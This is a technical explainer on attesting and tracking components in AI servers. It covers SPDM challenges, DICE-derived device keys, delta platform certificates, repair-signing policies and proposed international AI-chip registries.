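The key check works only if the verifier has a record of which key to expect. If it accepts every key the GPU's maker has certified, it will also accept K13, because G13 is genuine.

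### One SPDM exchange

Servers can challenge their parts to prove their identity through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), developed by DMTF, a non-profit industry association for systems management. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Architecture White Paper* (2024) introduces the protocol. SPDM is now also an international standard, ISO/IEC 25706:2026, *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection*.

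Suppose a server's management controller challenges a network card. With the SPDM 1.1 commands that NVIDIA (2025) lists for its devices, the exchange has six steps:

1. The controller sends GET_VERSION, GET_CAPABILITIES and NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS. The two sides agree on a protocol version, a hash function (SHA-384) and a signature method (elliptic-curve signatures on the curve P-384).
2. The controller sends GET_DIGESTS. The card returns a hash of each set of certificates it holds, so the controller can skip the next download if it already has a copy.
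3. The controller sends GET_CERTIFICATE, receives the certificates and checks their issuer path up to a root it trusts. This doesn't yet identify the card, because anyone can copy a certificate.
4. The controller sends CHALLENGE with a new nonce. The card adds a random number of its own and signs a hash of the exchange.
5. The controller checks the signature with the public key in the card's certificate.
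6. The controller sends GET_MEASUREMENTS with another nonce. The card returns signed hashes of its firmware, which the controller compares with reference values.

The signature in step 4 has the form

signature = Sign(private key, H(earlier messages ‖ controller's nonce ‖ card's reply)).

The signature covers the earlier messages as well as the nonce, so nobody between the controller and the card can change the agreed algorithms without causing an error.

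The reply proves that the holder of the private key took part, but not that the card is in this server. An intruder who controls the software that carries the messages could forward the challenge to the real G9 in another machine. Forwarding is harder when the management controller sends the challenge over the server's internal wiring. Someone with enough skill and equipment might also extract a private key from a chip, and a device with a copy of the key would then pass the check.

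A remote verifier needs access to the controller's results. OpenBMC's *redfish spdm attestation*, a design for open-source management controller firmware, proposes exposing device certificates and measurements through Redfish. The verifier can rely on the controller's conclusion or check the card's signature itself, which is safer if the verifier can supply its own nonce.

### How DICE derives device keys

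SPDM defines the messages but not how a device gets its keys. Many devices use DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, which TianoCore's *Looking Forward* describes as a scheme for embedded devices that lack full TPM capability. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG DICE Concise Evidence Binding for SPDM* covers how to use DICE with SPDM.

A DICE device starts with a random secret that is unique to it. The first code to run combines this secret with a hash of the next piece of firmware:

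first derived secret = F(device secret, H(first firmware))

second derived secret = F(first derived secret, H(next firmware))

The derivation function F is one-way, so later firmware can't recover the device secret from a derived one. Before each firmware layer starts, the device blocks access to the earlier secret. It generates key pairs from the derived secrets, and each layer certifies the next layer's key. Changing the firmware changes the keys derived after that point.

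NVIDIA's ConnectX-9 network card shows how this works in a product. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the card has six levels of certificate:

| Certificates | Origin | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| L1 to L3 | Embedded in the device image | Device image |
| L4 | Installed during manufacturing | Write-protected memory |
| L5 and L6 | Generated during startup | Volatile memory, which loses its contents without power |

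The private key for L6 signs the card's measurements. According to NVIDIA, L5 in the ConnectX-8 includes a hash of the hardware configuration and the first replaceable firmware, and L6 includes a hash of the firmware that runs afterward. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes the same arrangement for the BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors.

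L4 is the best certificate for a component list to refer to because it comes from the factory and stays on the card. L1 to L3 are probably the same on every card with that image, so they can't identify one card. L5 and L6 are new after each startup, and a firmware update changes their contents.

The Open Compute Project's *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023) similarly distinguishes a device's long-lived identity key from the separate attestation key that signs its measurements. The device's owner may replace the attestation key, but the document advises against changing the identity key in the field, so a link to the identity key should last longer.

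DICE is still developing. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026) is a July draft of version 1.3 for public comment, and it says not to design products from it.

### Which parts have a key

The parts of an AI server differ widely in what they can prove:

| Part | Key that can sign a challenge | What changes after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GPU, Hopper generation or later | Yes | The GPU's key and certificate |
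| High-bandwidth memory | None of its own | The whole GPU package, including its key |
| GPU baseboard | Possibly, in security chips on the board | The keys of those chips |
| ConnectX-9 network card | Yes | The card's key and certificate |
| Drive | On some models | The drive's key, if it has one |
| Server processor | On models with confidential computing | The processor's key |
| DDR5 memory module | No | Only the reported data |

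A verifier's policy has to allow for this variety. Poirier's *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* proposes separate claims for devices that support SPDM and for older PCIe devices that do not. A verifier could similarly require a signature from every GPU and accept a serial number from a memory module. It should not accept a serial number from a GPU that is supposed to have a key, because an intruder could then avoid the signature check by installing a card that doesn't respond to it.

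### NVIDIA GPUs

NVIDIA provides GPU attestation as part of confidential computing, which protects data in use from other software on the server, including the operating system. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) studies the system on Hopper GPUs and reconstructs its design from scattered sources, because NVIDIA has published few specifications.

A developer's post on NVIDIA's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, outlines how to verify a Hopper GPU. The verifier's software generates a nonce and requests a report from NVIDIA's driver. The driver passes the request to a processor inside the GPU, which returns signed measurements through SPDM. The software gets the GPU's certificate, checks its certificate chain and revocation status, and uses it to verify the report's signature. It then compares the measurements of the driver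 and the VBIOS, the card's startup firmware, with reference values.

When a technician replaces G5 with G9, the GPU's key and certificate change. The reference values stay the same if both cards are the same model with the same driver and firmware. Both cards' certificates also chain to NVIDIA's root key. Verification therefore succeeds before and after the repair, and it would also succeed with G13. It confirms that a genuine GPU is running known firmware, but it doesn't check whether that GPU is the one that was installed last month.

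To detect the swap, the verifier has to keep a list of expected keys and update it after each repair:

new expected keys = {K1, K2, K3, K4, K5, K6, K7, K8} − {K5} + {K9}.

If G9 comes from a warehouse and has an older VBIOS, its key will match the updated list, but its measurements may not match the reference values. The owner should treat a mismatch as a firmware problem first, since the signature has already identified the card.

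The key is in the GPU chip, while the serial number may belong to the card. If a workshop replaces the chip on a faulty card and leaves the old serial number in place, an inventory will show no change, but a challenge will reveal a new key. The owner then has to decide whether to record the card as repaired or new.

High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that a GPU uses for its own data, doesn't need a separate entry in the component list. The manufacturer mounts the memory stacks in the same package as the GPU, so a technician can't replace one in a data center. Replacing the memory means replacing the GPU package, which in the field normally means replacing the whole card, so the GPU's entry and key change with the memory.

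Before relying on these checks, an owner should confirm that attestation works in the server's normal operating mode, since NVIDIA's process is part of a confidential computing feature that many owners leave off. The verifier can get NVIDIA certificates from a public web service, NVIDIA Device Identity Services, rather than from the server under inspection.

### GPU baseboards and network cards

In many AI servers, the GPUs plug into a baseboard that connects them to one another and to the rest of the machine. The baseboard is a separate part with its own firmware, so a GPU's key can't identify it. Replacing the baseboard may or may not involve replacing the GPUs.

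NVIDIA can identify some boards through external roots of trust, small security chips that each protect another component. The March 2026 guide to its switch systems lists such chips for the management controller, a programmable chip and the processor's startup firmware. According to NVIDIA, only the part performing the attestation can access its identity key, and NVIDIA provides a certificate for each key.

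A GPU baseboard can use the same method, but the owner needs the model's documentation to find out which chips have keys. If a technician moves all eight GPUs to a new baseboard, the GPUs keep their keys, but any security chips on the new board have different ones. If the technician replaces the board and GPUs as one unit, all of these keys change. The component list should therefore have a separate entry for the baseboard.

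NVIDIA's products differ in whether the owner can add a certificate. The ConnectX-9 network card stores NVIDIA's certificates in one slot and lets customers install their own in others. NVIDIA's external root-of-trust chips support only certificates that lead back to an NVIDIA root (NVIDIA, 2026). An owner who wants to sign for every approved part can therefore store a certificate on the network card itself, but needs a separate record for the root-of-trust chips.

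### Drives and processors

The Seagate drives in the NIST demonstration had their own identity keys, so drives can support this kind of check, but support varies by model. A self-encrypting drive doesn't necessarily have an identity key. Its encryption key protects the stored data and normally can't sign a challenge.

Whether a drive can prove its identity also depends on how it is connected. The Open Compute Project allows a storage controller to act as a bridge, which relays messages between the verifier and a drive without verifying the drive itself. If a controller doesn't relay SPDM messages, the verifier may be unable to challenge the drive, even if the drive has a working key. The verifier then has to rely on the drive's serial number, if the controller reports one.

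Current AMD EPYC and Intel Xeon server processors with confidential computing contain keys that their makers certify. Software in a protected virtual machine can request a signed report and check it against the maker's certificate. The report is good evidence that the processor is genuine, but it does not always identify the particular chip. On AMD systems, for example, the server's operator can hide the chip's identifier, and a cloud provider can use a key that identifies the provider instead of the chip.

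If a processor also provides the server's TPM in firmware, replacing it has the same effect on the certificates as replacing a TPM chip.

### Memory modules

A DDR5 memory module stores its description in a small chip with 1,024 bytes of permanent memory, a scheme called serial presence detect. The server's firmware reads this chip at startup to learn the module's size and speed. The chip also contains the model number and a nine-byte identifier for the module:

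- The manufacturer takes two bytes.
- The factory takes one byte.
- The date of manufacture takes two bytes.
- The serial number takes four bytes.

The serial number only has to be unique in combination with the other values. Two modules from the same manufacturer could share a four-byte serial number if they came from different factories or weeks. An issuer who wants to identify M33 reliably should therefore record all nine bytes, though many inventory programs show only the serial number.

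Standard DDR5 modules have no private key for signing a challenge. Write protection can prevent accidental changes to the stored data, but a dishonest supplier with the right equipment can still copy one module's identifier to another. If the declared list contains M33, the verifier can confirm only that a module reports M33's data.

A delta certificate can't remove this limit, because even a thorough repair company can only read the data, inspect the label and compare both with its purchase records. Owners who need stronger evidence for memory have to control the supply and storage of spare modules. Memory expansion devices that use CXL, a connection standard related to PCIe, can support SPDM, but the 32 modules in the example server are not CXL devices.

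### Linking a GPU's key to the component list

A verifier can now identify G9 by its key, but it still needs to link that key to the entry for G9. Without that link, the verifier can confirm that a card reports the serial number G9 and that some genuine GPU has responded, but not that both results concern the declared card.

Version 1.1 of the profile has no suitable field for referring to a GPU's device certificate, because the certificate link in its component entry refers to a platform certificate. An issuer could put a hash of the GPU's certificate in a free-form platform property, but the verifier would need special software to find and interpret it.

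The 2.x profiles appear to solve this. The Trusted Computing Group's identifier codes, as listed in Debian's copy of the OpenSSL cryptography library, include trait categories for SPDM certificates, DICE certificates and public keys. They also include a category for a component's location, which could record the slot that the version 1.1 entry leaves out.

With these categories, the entry for G9 in a 2.x delta certificate could look like this:

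| Trait | Value |
|---|---|
| Status | Added |
| Class | 0x00010006 (GPU) |
| Manufacturer | Example Graphics |
| Model | EG-80 |
| Serial number | G9 |
| Location | GPU slot 5 |
| SPDM certificate | A reference to G9's factory certificate |

In NSA Cybersecurity's definitions, a certificate reference can use the certificate's hash, its issuer's name and serial number, or both. These methods come from version 1.1. Other traits can hold the full certificate or only the public key. If the GPU's maker issues a new certificate for the same key, the hash no longer matches. The public key still matches, but the verifier then needs to get the certificate from another source to check who made the GPU.

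To use the link, the verifier calculates the declared list, challenges each GPU and looks for the declared certificate in the issuer path of the key that signed the response. It has to check both the certificate and the signature, because a copied certificate would match the list and any genuine GPU could produce a valid signature. Only the holder of G9's private key can pass both checks.

The repair company should also challenge G9 in the server before signing the delta. If the company copies the certificate from a shipping record instead, it might certify the key of a card that is still in a warehouse.

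Version 2.1 very likely allows this link. According to NSA Cybersecurity, versions 2.0 and 2.1 share the same format for the component list. However, OpenSSL's list lacks the country-of-origin trait that appears in paccor's definitions, so the list may be based on a text earlier than 2.1. The Trusted Computing Group describes version 2.1's component information as extendable, but its summary gives only the manufacturer, model, serial number and network addresses as examples. None of this suggests that an issuer has to include a device certificate.

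It is also unclear whether any server manufacturer fills in these traits for its GPUs. Paccor includes code that sorts certificate files into the Trusted Computing Group's categories, so there is a tool for making the link. But the drive in NSA Cybersecurity's sample laptop list has no device certificate. An owner who wants the link should specify it in the purchase contract and ask for a sample certificate. Until then, the owner can keep a signed list of GPU keys for each server.

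### The Open Compute Project design

The Open Compute Project's attestation design starts from the individual devices instead of a certificate for the whole server. The platform finds which devices are present, collects their measurements, and checks their certificates and signatures. It then accepts each device or takes some other action. The verifier can run on the main processor, the management controller or a dedicated device, or as an outside service.

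This design suits repairs in several ways. The verifier can check a device at any time, including when it first goes into service and periodically afterward. The design usually treats each part that a technician can replace, such as a PCIe card or a drive, as a separate device. The platform can admit a device fully, admit it with reduced capacity, exclude it or disable it, so an eight-GPU server with one unexplained GPU could keep running on the other seven.

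The design's main weakness for this purpose is that it does not require a list of particular devices. The verifier compares each device's measurements with a reference manifest, which may include a list of allowed identities or only hashes of approved firmware. With firmware hashes alone, the platform would accept any of G5, G9 and G13. The platform also records each device's public keys when it discovers the device, so it could detect a new key later, but the first record only shows what was in the server at that moment.

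A platform certificate with device keys would provide the missing list, and the Open Compute Project's process would regularly check each device against it. Together they would cover GPUs and network cards well but would exclude memory modules, because the design requires every attesting device to have a hardware root of trust.

The design also lets an owner sign an alternate certificate for a device's identity key and either add it to the original certificates or replace them. Keeping the originals is safer because the device cannot be securely reset in the field without them. A separate specification from the Open Compute Project, with contributors from AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Broadcom, defines terms for organizations that issue their own identity certificates for a device.

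With such a certificate, a verifier can tell the owner's GPUs from other genuine ones. But the certificate stays with the card when someone moves it. If the owner has certified G13 as a spare, it will pass this check in any of the owner's servers, even if a technician installed it without permission. A signature made with K13 shows that the card is genuine and that it is G13, but not who approved installing it in this server.

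## Telling an authorized replacement from a substituted part

Before accepting a replacement part, a verifier needs three answers:

- Is the part genuine?
- Does the newest delta certificate list it?
- Was the signer of that delta entitled to approve the change?

Any one of these can fail while the other two hold. A trusted repair company may unknowingly sign a delta for a counterfeit card. A genuine card from the owner's spares may be installed without a delta. An intruder may install a genuine card and sign its delta with a key they generated themselves, which only the check on the signer would reveal.

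A GPU's key can help answer the first two questions but not the third. M33, a memory module, has no key, so the decision about it depends almost entirely on who signed the delta certificate and how carefully they checked the part.

### Where the right to sign comes from

Version 1.1 of the profile lets "any authorized entity" that changes a machine issue a delta certificate, but the Trusted Computing Group does not specify who authorizes that entity. According to the group's summary of version 2.1, any entity can issue a platform certificate, so the verifier's policy determines who counts as authorized.

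A good policy specifies which kinds of change each issuer may approve. The simplest policy, a list of accepted issuers, gives each one too much power, because a company that the owner trusts to replace memory could also approve a new main board. The Trusted Computing Group's attestation framework notes that several parties may vouch for the same claim and that some may deserve less trust for it than others. A manufacturer, for example, may be the best source on how it designed the hardware.

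Whoever runs the verifier writes this policy and supplies the trust anchors, the public keys that the verifier trusts from the start. A customer or government inspector who runs a separate verifier can therefore choose to trust different issuers than the owner does.

General permission to replace GPUs is also different from approval to replace G5 on a particular day. The delta can show that the repair company signed it, and the policy can show that the company may sign for GPUs, but neither shows that anyone requested this repair. In the NIST guide, Diamond and colleagues treat the factory's parts list as a baseline that an organization may update once its change-management process has approved a hardware change. Under that practice, the approval predates the certificate, and the verifier can look for it in a repair order or similar record.

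### Five possible signers

The server's manufacturer can compare G9 with its own records if it supplied the card, and it probably protects its signing keys better than a small repair company can. Dell used a hardware security module, a device that keeps private keys away from ordinary software, to sign the certificates for the laptops in the NIST demonstration. But the manufacturer is not in the data center, so it has to rely on someone else's report that G9 is in the server and that the owner wanted it there. It also has a commercial reason to refuse to sign for competitors' parts, even genuine ones.

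A reseller can trace the card to a purchase and can sign for changes it makes before a sale. It is less suited to signing for later repairs because it usually never sees the server again. It also profits when the parts it sold pass inspection. Diamond and colleagues' list of threats to hardware supply chains includes front companies that look like legitimate suppliers and pass on malicious components. A policy should therefore not accept a reseller merely because it has a certificate and an invoice.

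The repair contractor is the only outside party that handles the card. Its technician can read the label, install the card and challenge it in its slot before anyone signs. But the same company does the work and certifies it, so a dishonest technician could cover up a theft with a signed record. A large owner may also use a dozen contractors, each with its own keys and standards for protecting them.

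The data center's owner knows whether it authorized the repair and has the repair orders to prove it. The owner also stays with the server longer than any contractor, which helps when someone has to find an old delta certificate. But the owner's employees can be dishonest too, and an owner who has promised an outsider not to change the hardware has an obvious conflict of interest.

An independent auditor has no stake in the repair and can reassure people who don't trust the owner. But auditors are expensive, and a server earns nothing while it waits for one. An auditor who arrives a week later can confirm that G9 is in the server but has to rely on records to learn how it got there. The owner also usually pays the auditor, which makes the auditor somewhat less independent.

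For the owner's own checks, it is probably best for the contractor to sign the delta certificate and the owner to approve the repair order, because the contractor has seen the replacement card and the owner knows whether it should be there. The manufacturer should sign for a main board, because the change may affect its original security claims.

### When the owner answers to an inspector

Suppose a government lets a company buy GPUs on condition that they stay in one data center. The company removes GPU G5, sends it abroad, installs G9 in its place and signs a delta certificate that records the exchange. The company's verifier will accept the server because the delta is accurate, G9 is genuine and the company approved the change.

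An inspector shouldn't accept G9 on the same evidence as the owner, because the inspector wants to know whether the exchange was a real repair. The owner is the party under inspection, so the inspector's policy should not let the owner give the final approval. Under that policy, G9 is a substituted part at least until someone independent confirms the repair, even though the owner's policy classes it as an authorized replacement.

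US prosecutors allege that smugglers sent Supermicro servers to China and left thousands of replicas in the warehouse where the real ones were supposed to be (Fortune, 2026). According to the charges, the defendants moved serial-number labels onto the replicas to get them through inspection, and later used the replicas to deceive auditors from the US Department of Commerce.

If the allegations are true, the matching labels were almost no evidence that the hardware was original, because the owner controlled both the labels and the building. Replicas could not, on their own, have answered a challenge that required the keys in the original TPMs and GPUs. The inspector would still need to send that challenge from equipment the owner doesn't control, over a direct connection to the machine, because the owner could otherwise relay it to the real hardware elsewhere.

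An inspector can also treat the owner's deltas as notices of changes that still need approval. On the first visit, the inspector records the keys of all eight GPUs. The inspector then uses each delta to identify which card to ask about, and the owner keeps the failed card on site until the inspector has seen it. This delays warranty returns and takes up storage, but it lets the inspector examine G5 itself instead of a record of its removal.

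### A sample policy

The following policy is for an owner who runs the verifier for the example server and uses one repair contractor. It starts with the changes each issuer may sign for:

| Change | Who may sign | Who must also approve |
|---|---|---|
| Memory module | Contractor or manufacturer | The owner's hardware manager |
| GPU | Contractor or manufacturer | The owner's hardware manager |
| Main board, with T1 kept | Manufacturer | The owner's security team |
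| TPM | Nobody, since the server needs a new platform certificate | The owner's security team |

The verifier applies these limits to every entry in a delta:

accept the delta only if (issuer, component class) is an allowed pair for every changed entry.

If the contractor signed a delta that records both a new memory module and a new main board, the verifier rejects the whole delta. It can't accept the memory change alone, because the rest of the chain would then build on a component list that nobody signed. An issuer may also use a vague class code that describes a GPU only as a processor, so the policy should apply the strictest processor rule to any processor entry without a specific type.

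A delta can change more than the parts list. The sample delta in version 1.1 also has a new web address for the expected startup measurements, and a dishonest issuer could use such a change to supply its own expected measurements. Under this policy, the contractor may add a repair order number as a platform property but may not change any other property or web address.

The next table lists the remaining rules and shows which come from version 1.1 of the profile. The summary of version 2.1 confirms only that the verifier's policy determines which issuers to trust.

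| Rule | Origin |
|---|---|
| The delta refers to its base certificate and has the same machine details | Version 1.1 |
| The delta lists only what changed | Version 1.1 |
| The TPM is the same, and the manufacturer's security claims still hold | Version 1.1 |
| The issuer may sign only for certain component classes | Addition, using the profile's class codes |
| A repair order identifies the server, the old part and the new part before work starts | Addition |
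| A second person, from outside the contractor, approves the repair order | Addition |
| The contractor files the delta within 72 hours of the repair | Addition |
| The chain ends with the newest certificate in the owner's record | Addition |
| Each GPU answers a challenge with the key in its entry | Addition, using fields in the 2.x formats |

The verifier relies mainly on the repair order to distinguish the approved card from any other, because the order identifies G9 before the technician opens the server. The owner should keep the orders in a system that the contractor can't edit. Otherwise, a dishonest technician could write both the order and the delta.

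A certificate contains only one issuer's signature, so the second approval has to go in the repair order. The approver should look up G9 in the stock records and confirm that G5 failed, for instance from the server's error log, because approving the order without checking adds little but delay.

The 72-hour limit is only an example. The verifier should count from when the server returned to service to when the delta reached the owner's record, because the issuer chooses the date in the certificate and could backdate it. Until the delta arrives, the server could run less sensitive work. The Trusted Computing Group leaves such decisions to the relying party, which may admit a machine, refuse it, try to fix the problem or add a log entry.

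The owner also has to decide how often the verifier takes an inventory. If it does so once a day, an unapproved card can run for almost 24 hours before anyone notices. The grace period doesn't extend that time, because it applies only when an approved order lists the card.

### Applying the policy

The table applies the policy to seven cases. In the first six, G5 was the original card. In the seventh, someone has reinstalled G9, which the owner had replaced with G11, and withheld the delta certificate that lists G11. The GPU entries include keys.

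| Case | Genuine? | In the newest delta? | Signer entitled? | Result | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved swap to G9, with a delta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accept | Whether the approver checked the facts |
| Approved swap to G9, delta not yet filed | Yes | No | No delta yet | Limited use for up to 72 hours | Whether the delta will match the order |
| Genuine G13, with no order or delta | Yes | No | No delta | Reject | Whether it was an attack or a repair without paperwork |
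| Card with G9's serial number but another key | Unknown until the verifier checks the key's certificate | Number matches, key does not | Yes, but for the real G9 | Reject | Where the real G9 is |
| G13, with a delta from a dishonest technician | Yes | Yes | For GPUs in general, but not for this swap | Reject, because no order matches | What else the technician has signed |
| G13, with a delta from a stolen signing key | Yes | Yes | No, though the signature is valid | Reject, because no order matches | When the theft happened |
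| G9 back in the server, newest delta withheld | Yes | No | Yes, for the older deltas | Reject, because the chain is out of date | Whether the owner's record is itself correct |

Without a key in the entry for G9, the verifier would accept the card with the copied serial number.

The verifier can't tell the technician's delta from the thief's. Both have a valid signature from a contractor who may replace GPUs, so without the rule on repair orders the verifier would accept both. But the owner has to respond to them differently. After a key theft, the contractor's certificate authority can revoke the key's certificate, and the owner then has to review every delta signed with that key since the theft. The dates inside those deltas are unreliable because the thief could choose them, but the owner's record shows when each delta arrived.

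When a technician is dishonest, no key has been stolen, and version 1.1 doesn't list a false statement by the issuer as a reason to revoke a delta certificate. The contractor may agree to revoke the false delta anyway. If it doesn't, the owner needs a list of individual certificates that the verifier should refuse, which is another addition to the profile.

A card that someone installs and removes between two checks does not appear in the table, because the verifier never detects it. A sensor on the server's cover could help. Diamond and colleagues describe HP Inc. laptops that detect when the cover is removed and record each removal in protected hardware. With a similar sensor in a server, the owner could compare each opening with the repair orders and investigate any that has no matching order.

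None of these rules stops a technician from reporting a healthy card, G5, as failed, obtaining a proper order, installing the approved replacement, G9, and keeping G5. The server correctly passes every check because it contains the right parts, and the verifier no longer checks for G5.

### Where the removed GPU went

The delta for this repair marks G5 as removed. Version 1.1 has no field for why a part was removed or where it went. The contractor could add a free-form property such as "G5 returned to manufacturer", but the profile doesn't require one, and verification software would probably ignore it.

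G5 might be returned to its maker under warranty, stored, resold or shredded. If somebody installs it in another server that has a platform certificate, a delta for that server may list G5 as added. But the two deltas don't refer to each other, and checking one server doesn't require reading the other's chain. If someone copies G5's serial number onto other cards, several servers could declare and report a G5 at once, and each could pass its own check.

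To catch this, the verifiers need a shared record of where each part is. The record applies one rule:

for every part, the number of servers that declare it ≤ 1.

The record for G5 might develop like this:

| Event | Entry for G5 |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer ships server A with G5 | In server A |
| A delta for server A removes G5 | In storage |
| A delta for server B adds G5 | In server B |
| A delta for server C adds G5 | Conflict, because server B still declares G5 |

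The conflict may be an innocent mistake if a technician moved G5 from server B to server C and nobody filed the removal, or if someone mistyped a serial number. The owner can resolve the conflict by challenging both cards, since normally only one can hold K5. The record should also include the observed inventories, because someone who hides a card is unlikely to file an accurate delta for it.

Searching for duplicates won't reveal a card that has simply disappeared. For that, the owner has to count. Suppose a company has 100 servers with eight GPUs each and buys 40 spares, so it starts with 840 cards. During the year, 30 cards fail and technicians replace them. The company's records now show

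800 in servers + 10 spares + 25 returned to the maker + 3 destroyed = 838.

Two cards are missing, even though all 100 servers match their certificates. The total is only as reliable as the evidence for each group. The maker can confirm the returns, but a dishonest manager could report the two missing cards as destroyed, and the numbers would then add up.

One owner's record also covers only that owner's cards. If the maker repairs G5 and sells it to another company, that company needs access to the same record to notice a second G5. Competing companies may not want to reveal how many GPUs they have. They could perhaps submit a hash of each card's public key instead of its serial number, which would reveal duplicates without publishing a readable inventory. The operator of the record would still learn how many cards each company reported.

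The choice of identifier matters too, because someone can move a label or change a serial number in firmware. nacicankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* discusses an identifier that the manufacturer fuses into the silicon. Changing it to a chosen value would mean rebuilding part of the circuit, and a laboratory can look for signs of this. The identifier stays with the chip even if a workshop moves the chip to another card. But the number can be copied, so a remote verifier should prefer a signature from the chip's key, and the fused number should be used for physical inspections.

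### Proposals for tracking AI chips

Several proposals for governing AI depend on shared records of this kind, because the most capable AI systems need very large numbers of chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an international registry in which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer to a ledger that auditors could check. It does not settle how to put an identifier on each chip cheaply without damaging it, and it suggests limiting the registry to certain chips or quantities to protect individuals' privacy. Convergence Analysis, a research group, examines a possible US version in *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*.

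*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a central database of serial numbers, ownership history, declared uses, and transfers across organizations or borders, with outside audits and surprise inspections. The database would cover the sale of a repaired G5 to another company, but it might not cover a move between two servers in the same building. Delta certificates record that kind of change, so they could complement the database.

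Under the scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the last registered holder is responsible for a chip that goes missing. This would give the owner of the example server a strong reason to get a receipt for G5. The same paper argues that random audits would probably be enough, since a data center for training the largest models needs so many chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how inspectors might choose a random sample of chips by identifier, and the operator would then have to provide access to those chips.

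Random sampling works well against large diversions and poorly against single swaps. If a fraction f of the chips is missing or false, a sample of n chips will include at least one of them with a probability of about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Suppose a data center has 10,000 GPUs and 200 are missing. Checking a sample of 150 has about a 95 percent chance of revealing the problem. If only one GPU is missing, the chance is 1.5 percent. A government worried about large hidden clusters may find sampling acceptable, but an owner worried about one malicious card in one server has to check every card.

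All of these records depend on honest entries. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) expects that a census of AI chips could reach very high coverage fairly easily, because a few multinational companies hold most of them. It also warns that governments may be able to make companies under their jurisdiction falsify records. The risk is similar to that of an owner certifying its own repairs, except that the false entries would result from government pressure, which a domestic auditor might also face.

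Failed chips need their own rule, because someone could explain a missing GPU by claiming it broke. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, includes a register of chip serial numbers and would count broken or decommissioned chips as functional until the treaty's technical body certified their destruction. Under that rule, G5 would stay on the register after the repair, and a manager's statement would not be enough to record the two missing cards in the earlier example as destroyed. The draft would leave clusters of up to 16 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, or their equivalent, unmonitored. One eight-GPU server would fall below that limit, but three in the same building would exceed it.

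The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced by members of the US Congress in May 2025, focuses on location. *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by its supporters, says companies would have to verify that advanced AI chips remain in authorized places. They could do this through facility inspections, company statements or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said NVIDIA's staff had told him privately that the company could meet them. In mid-November 2026, the bill was one of three on chip security under consideration for the Senate's annual defense bill.

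The three methods would provide different evidence about a repaired server. A company's statement has the same weakness as a delta that an owner signs for an inspector. An inspector on site could ask to see G5 and challenge its key. A signal from G5 could show that the card was still in an approved country, but not which server it was in or who had installed it. A GPU that has really failed may not be able to send a signal.

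## Repairing AI servers: vendor support and the number of certificates needed

A policy for accepting replaced parts works only if somebody records each repair in a form that the verifier can read. The server's manufacturer is the obvious choice to do this. Dell's guides to version 1 of its checking tool, HPE's 2024 security guide and Intel's recent documentation all explain how to compare a machine with its factory list, but none describes a service in which a field engineer issues a delta certificate after a repair. Lenovo comes closest, with software that prepares the data for a delta certificate.

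### Servers

Dell's tool for PowerEdge servers, Secured Component Verification, compares a server with a certificate that Dell signed in the factory. Dell's server guide (2020) limited the tool to customers who receive their servers directly, and excluded resellers and part replacement. A later guide for the PowerEdge R960, covering versions 1.5 to 1.8, keeps this exclusion. The tool reports any change to a listed part as a "Mismatch". If M33 replaced M1 in such a server, every later check would show a mismatch, and the guides give the owner no way to record that someone had approved the repair.

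A GPU swap might not cause a mismatch. The 2020 guide's supported components include main boards, processors, memory, drives, power supplies and network cards, but not GPUs. That version also did not support InfiniBand, a type of network connection common in AI clusters. An owner therefore needs to know which parts the certificate covers before relying on a match.

The version 1 guides do not offer customers the newly signed component list that Boyens and colleagues described in 2022. The exclusion may be out of date, because Dell's manuals page, *Secured Component Verification (SCV)*, includes release notes for version 2.9.0 from 29 September 2026. Owners with version 2 can check its user's guide for the current rule on replaced parts.

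HPE stores the factory certificate in iLO, the server's management controller. On the Gen10 to Gen11 servers that HPE (2024) covers, the owner cannot update or delete this certificate in iLO, so the owner has to store any delta certificates elsewhere. The owner should download a copy of the factory certificate when the server arrives, because replacing the board that contains iLO would probably remove the stored copy.

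When HPE's verification tool finds a difference, HPE advises the owner to investigate whether it is an approved change or tampering. The tool can't distinguish between the two because it has only the factory list.

A separate HPE feature, Server Configuration Lock, works more like an approval process. It stores a fingerprint of the server's configuration, in the TPM where possible, and checks for changed memory modules, processors and PCIe devices at startup. If it finds a change, the server logs it, and an administrator has to enter a password before startup can continue. Someone with the password would therefore have to review the swap from G5 to G9 before the server returned to service, which is faster than waiting for the next inventory. But anyone who knows the password can approve the change, and HPE does not describe a signed approval that a remote verifier could check. The owner also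 has to store the password carefully, because HPE deliberately provides no way to reset it.

Some HPE servers have a switch that records each opening of the cover, even when the power is off, so the owner can compare these records with repair orders. Other brands also use iLO, HPE's server management controller. Hitachi Vantara's *Hitachi Advanced Server HA800 G6 Series Compute Security Reference Guide* (2025) includes sections on platform certificates and a verification tool.

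Intel's Transparent Supply Chain service signs factory data for machines from several manufacturers. Intel (2025) lists four kinds of file that a customer may be able to download for each machine: a spreadsheet of parts, a signed statement about that spreadsheet, a signed snapshot from the final factory test, and the platform certificate. The list does not include delta certificates. Intel (2024) includes a WRITEDELTAFILE command in its guide to the Linux tool but does not explain it, and Intel (2026) omits the command from the guide to the Windows tool.

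The spreadsheet could still help after a repair because it records more about each part than a version 1.1 component entry does. Intel requires the part's serial number, its location in the machine, the manufacturer's lot code, the date the factory received it and the name of the vendor that sold it. An investigator who finds an unexplained card can use these details to learn which card was originally in that slot and where it came from.

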